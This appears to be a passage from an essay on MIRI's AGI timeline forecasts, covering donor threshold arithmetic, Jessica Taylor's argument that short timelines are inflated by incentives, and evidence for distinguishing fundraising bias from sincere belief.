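Donors may also have reason to favour work that would help if AGI came early, even if they think that unlikely. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a paper on spreading safety work over time that less research will exist if AGI comes early, so each extra piece of it matters more. For example, if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the total work done, and researchers will have done a combined 100 years of work before an early AGI or 1,000 before a late one, an extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case. A donor choosing between work that helps only if AGI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late should then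 prefer the former if early AGI is more than about 9% likely. On most readings of MIRI's estimates, the probability is well above that, so the donor doesn't need a predicted date to choose.

The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, takes a similar view in *Enough about AI timelines*. She argues that a plan that changes with every small update to a forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. But she concedes that not every proposal is as robust as a pause and a good estimate can be well worth making.

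### Two charities and a 40% threshold

Other choices do depend on the forecast. Suppose a dollar given to one AI risk charity produces 3 units of value if AGI arrives before 2035 and none otherwise, while a dollar given to another produces 2 units if AGI arrives later and none otherwise.

Let *p* be the probability of AGI before 2035, and assume that AGI will arrive eventually. The first charity is worth 3*p* on average and the second 2(1 − *p*). The first is better only if 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 40%.

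| Probability of AGI before 2035 | First charity | Second charity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If there is a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, the second charity is worth less and the threshold falls to 36%.

"Act now" is a call to give today, but it doesn't specify a charity. MIRI's 2017 phrase doesn't help either, because the threshold falls within even its narrower reading, from the low thirties to the mid-forties.

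A donor with no idea how likely AGI is before 2035 could give 40% of the money to the first charity and 60% to the second. Each dollar would then produce 1.2 units whether AGI came before 2035 or after. This is a sensible hedge, and probably the best reply for someone who thinks dates are unknowable. But a donor who knew the probability was 20% would get a third more value by giving everything to the second charity.

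MIRI faced a similar choice in 2017 and used its own forecast to decide, moving towards research that might produce results sooner. If the forecast was good enough to redirect the research, it was also useful to the people funding that research.

Some MIRI staff seem to have had a more precise answer. A staff member later recalled that in about 2016 and 2017 various people there had moved to medians between 2030 and 2040, and that these hadn't shifted much since. Someone with a median of 2030 should clearly choose the first charity. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a median of 2040 implies about a 42% chance before 2035, which puts the first charity barely ahead. "Various people" may not have included the whole staff, and the average that MIRI published could have been lower. On the same assumption, Soares's 85% by 2070 gives roughly 40% before 2035, which is almost exactly the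 donor's threshold.

The 2023 poll's median of 2032 means a probability of more than 50% that AGI arrives before 2035. MIRI could have published a probability like this in 2017 without anyone having to name a year for AGI.

Yudkowsky's bets also required only a comparison with a threshold. He put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 16% or more without working out a full distribution. He could object that the Olympiad has clear rules and was at most four years away, whereas he thinks nobody has good evidence about the date of AGI. Even so, if a donor asked whether AGI before 2035 was more than 40% likely, the answer "I can't tell" would be useful, because it would be a reason to split the money.

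### Taylor's claim that short timelines are a scam

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published an essay in 2019 that called short AI timelines a scam. It begins with an unnamed AI organisation which claims that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons are secret, because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

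The description resembles MIRI, which had made most of its research private the year before. But Taylor didn't name the organisation, and her argument was about the whole field. She thought that three pressures pushed forecasts towards early dates:

- **Funding:** Projects that promise quick results attract more money. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. It won 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, though by Taylor's account many people already considered it a failure in 2013.
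- **Fear of rivals:** When Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department started a large programme in response. Some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues may have exaggerated the threat to get government money.
- **Treatment of critics:** AI researchers told Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, that he should offer a solution of his own. Taylor argued that such a rule keeps short timelines alive, because every critic has to supply a new story about how AGI might be built.

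She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them, and did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying. She also did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

One critic replied that words like "scam" accuse people of fraud, while the essay's evidence supports only the milder charge of unconscious bias, which everyone has. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its operator knows what it is. That is true of a pyramid scheme because its structure guarantees that most investors lose, but an AI forecast made for bad reasons can still turn out right.

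The same critic thought it would be easy to write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, and others in the discussion gave reasons to expect such a bias. Most AI researchers then considered AGI distant, they argued, and those who remembered earlier collapses in funding worried that hype would cause another. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had all publicly played down the idea that AGI was close. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a social pressure in the same direction, which is that people hesitate to act on a danger because they fear looking foolish. He uses this fear to explain why a student sitting alone, with nobody there to judge them, responds to signs of fire 75% of the time.

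These replies show that incentives in AI as a whole point both ways, but they are less reassuring about MIRI. One of Taylor's defenders pointed out that universities and think tanks sell advice, and that people want more advice about a technology they think is dangerous. That reasoning applies to a nonprofit whose whole purpose is to reduce the danger.

An earlier forecast wouldn't necessarily raise more money for MIRI. Its slow mathematical research in 2015 was easiest to justify if AGI was 15 to 40 years away. A very near date clearly strengthened its case only after it turned to politics in 2024. Its published median forecasts moved from 2048 to 2032 over that period, but AI also improved enormously, so the direction of the change doesn't show what caused it.

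Taylor's critics also defended secrecy. The MIRI employee with the kitchen example thought that discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would once have been harmful, and that a scientist who expects AGI soon because two techniques fit together well shouldn't announce the fact. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which researchers would publish their probability distribution and state what share of their reasons they were keeping private.

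That compromise would have answered most of the charge against MIRI. The employee worried more generally that a strategy can reveal the facts behind it. The United States justified the Space Shuttle with savings that obviously didn't add up, so the Soviet Union inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy. Similarly, if MIRI gave a very early date for AGI without reasons, rival laboratories might go looking for them. MIRI evidently judged that risk acceptable by January 2024, when it published the median of its staff poll.

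One participant who had sided with Taylor in 2019 admitted in 2025 that they had badly underestimated the practical and economic effects of AI. The people promoting AI had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. This counts against using Taylor's argument to dismiss short timelines, but it doesn't refute her account of the pressures, since a biased forecaster can still be right by luck. The 20-year period in her opening example also doesn't end until 2039.

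### Reports of timeline talk inside MIRI

Taylor described her time at MIRI in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit closely connected to MIRI. She wrote that she was told MIRI already knew of a working AGI design, and that she could quickly come up with one herself just by thinking about it. She found the claim ridiculous. If anyone at MIRI sincerely believed it, they must have thought AGI could be far closer than a donor would have guessed from the phrase about 2035.

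Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in a few places. His main example was her report that he had often said "we" must create a human emulation using nanotechnology designed by an AI. He said he would have called this his best concrete idea at the time, not a plan he was confident in, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. His reply doesn't mention timelines or the supposed AGI design, the part of her account that matters most here.

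People on any side can misremember those years. A critic commenting on MIRI's 2025 appeal described exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, then checked the old messages and warned readers that important details in the description were wrong.

Other people noticed a gap between private and public talk. In a discussion a few years after the 2017 update, someone asked whether leaders of MIRI and CFAR really had very short timelines and expected disaster. Others answered with quotations from MIRI, including the passage about 2035, but the questioner replied that the quotations didn't sound like what they had heard in private. Under Yudkowsky's post about Open Philanthropy, a commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to that organisation. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared others would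 conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

These reports are hearsay, and the second isn't about MIRI. If they are right, the public heard a milder version of what insiders believed, whereas a fundraising scam would require exaggeration. Secrecy still did harm. One participant in the earlier discussion compared the AI safety community to a herd in which most animals run because the leaders are running. If ten alarmed people all took their view from one person, a donor who meets all ten has heard only one independent opinion.

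### Telling incentives from sincere belief

People can be sincere and still reason with a bias, so both explanations are compatible with MIRI's staff meaning what they write. The explanations differ about why MIRI's forecasts change. Under the incentive account, the level of alarm depends on how much money it brings in, while under the sincere-belief account it depends on the evidence about AI.

| | Incentive account predicts | Sincere-belief account predicts | What happened |
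|---|---|---|---|
| Dates get shorter | Near fundraisers | After advances in AI | April 2017, after AlphaGo and eight months before a drive |
| Reserves are full | Alarm fades | Alarm doesn't depend on reserves | Alarm grew in 2021 and 2022 |
| Wording | Vague enough to survive any outcome | Uncertain, but with ranges or odds | Both kinds |
| Admissions that could cost donations | Rare | Fairly common | Several |
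| Private talk | Milder than the appeals | About the same | Reportedly more alarmed |

The timing of the 2017 estimate is the best evidence that fundraising influenced MIRI's timelines. MIRI had missed the first target of its 2016 fundraiser. Six months later it announced shorter timelines in a post where it also announced a larger budget and said there was a good chance it would return to two fundraisers a year. But AlphaGo's victories, which came between the older estimates and the new one, could also explain the change. They surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of the program's progress. MIRI also left the new estimate out of its December appeal, where it would surely have used it if it had shortened its timelines to raise money.

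The years without fundraisers are clearer evidence of sincere belief, and so are admissions such as MIRI's 2020 report that its main research programme had largely failed. MIRI had made a bigger change in its early years. It recalled in 2024 that it began by trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and gave up that aim around 2003 because Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence wouldn't bring greater morality.

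The incentive account can't be tested on MIRI's appeals if its defenders count both exaggeration and candour as evidence for it. They could explain the candour by arguing that admissions build trust and so bring in money later, which may be true.

Vague wording does less to distinguish the two accounts than critics suppose, because people who are honestly unsure also write "a few decades". Stronger evidence comes from cases where someone has a figure but publishes a vague phrase instead, as MIRI appears to have done in 2017. Vagueness also has a drawback for the speaker. In a comment on *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, someone with long timelines wished that a prominent person would state such timelines clearly while also endorsing the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That person might then still be credible if AGI did not arrive early but the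 danger was still real. Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year gives him some of that protection, but his remarks about children who may not grow up have probably removed much of it.

The table wouldn't show some kinds of bias. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join MIRI, so its staff could have unusually short timelines even if funding never influenced anyone's beliefs. A yearly poll that included former researchers would help to measure this. It would also show whether predicted dates shift suddenly after new AI systems come out or before fundraisers.

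The public appeals may also be the wrong place to test the incentive account. Most of MIRI's money after 2016 came from a few large funders, who could talk to its staff directly. If the need for money distorted what MIRI said about when AGI will arrive, it most likely did so in those conversations. Notes of what MIRI told Open Philanthropy before the 2017 and 2020 grants would therefore be better evidence than any of the seven public appeals.
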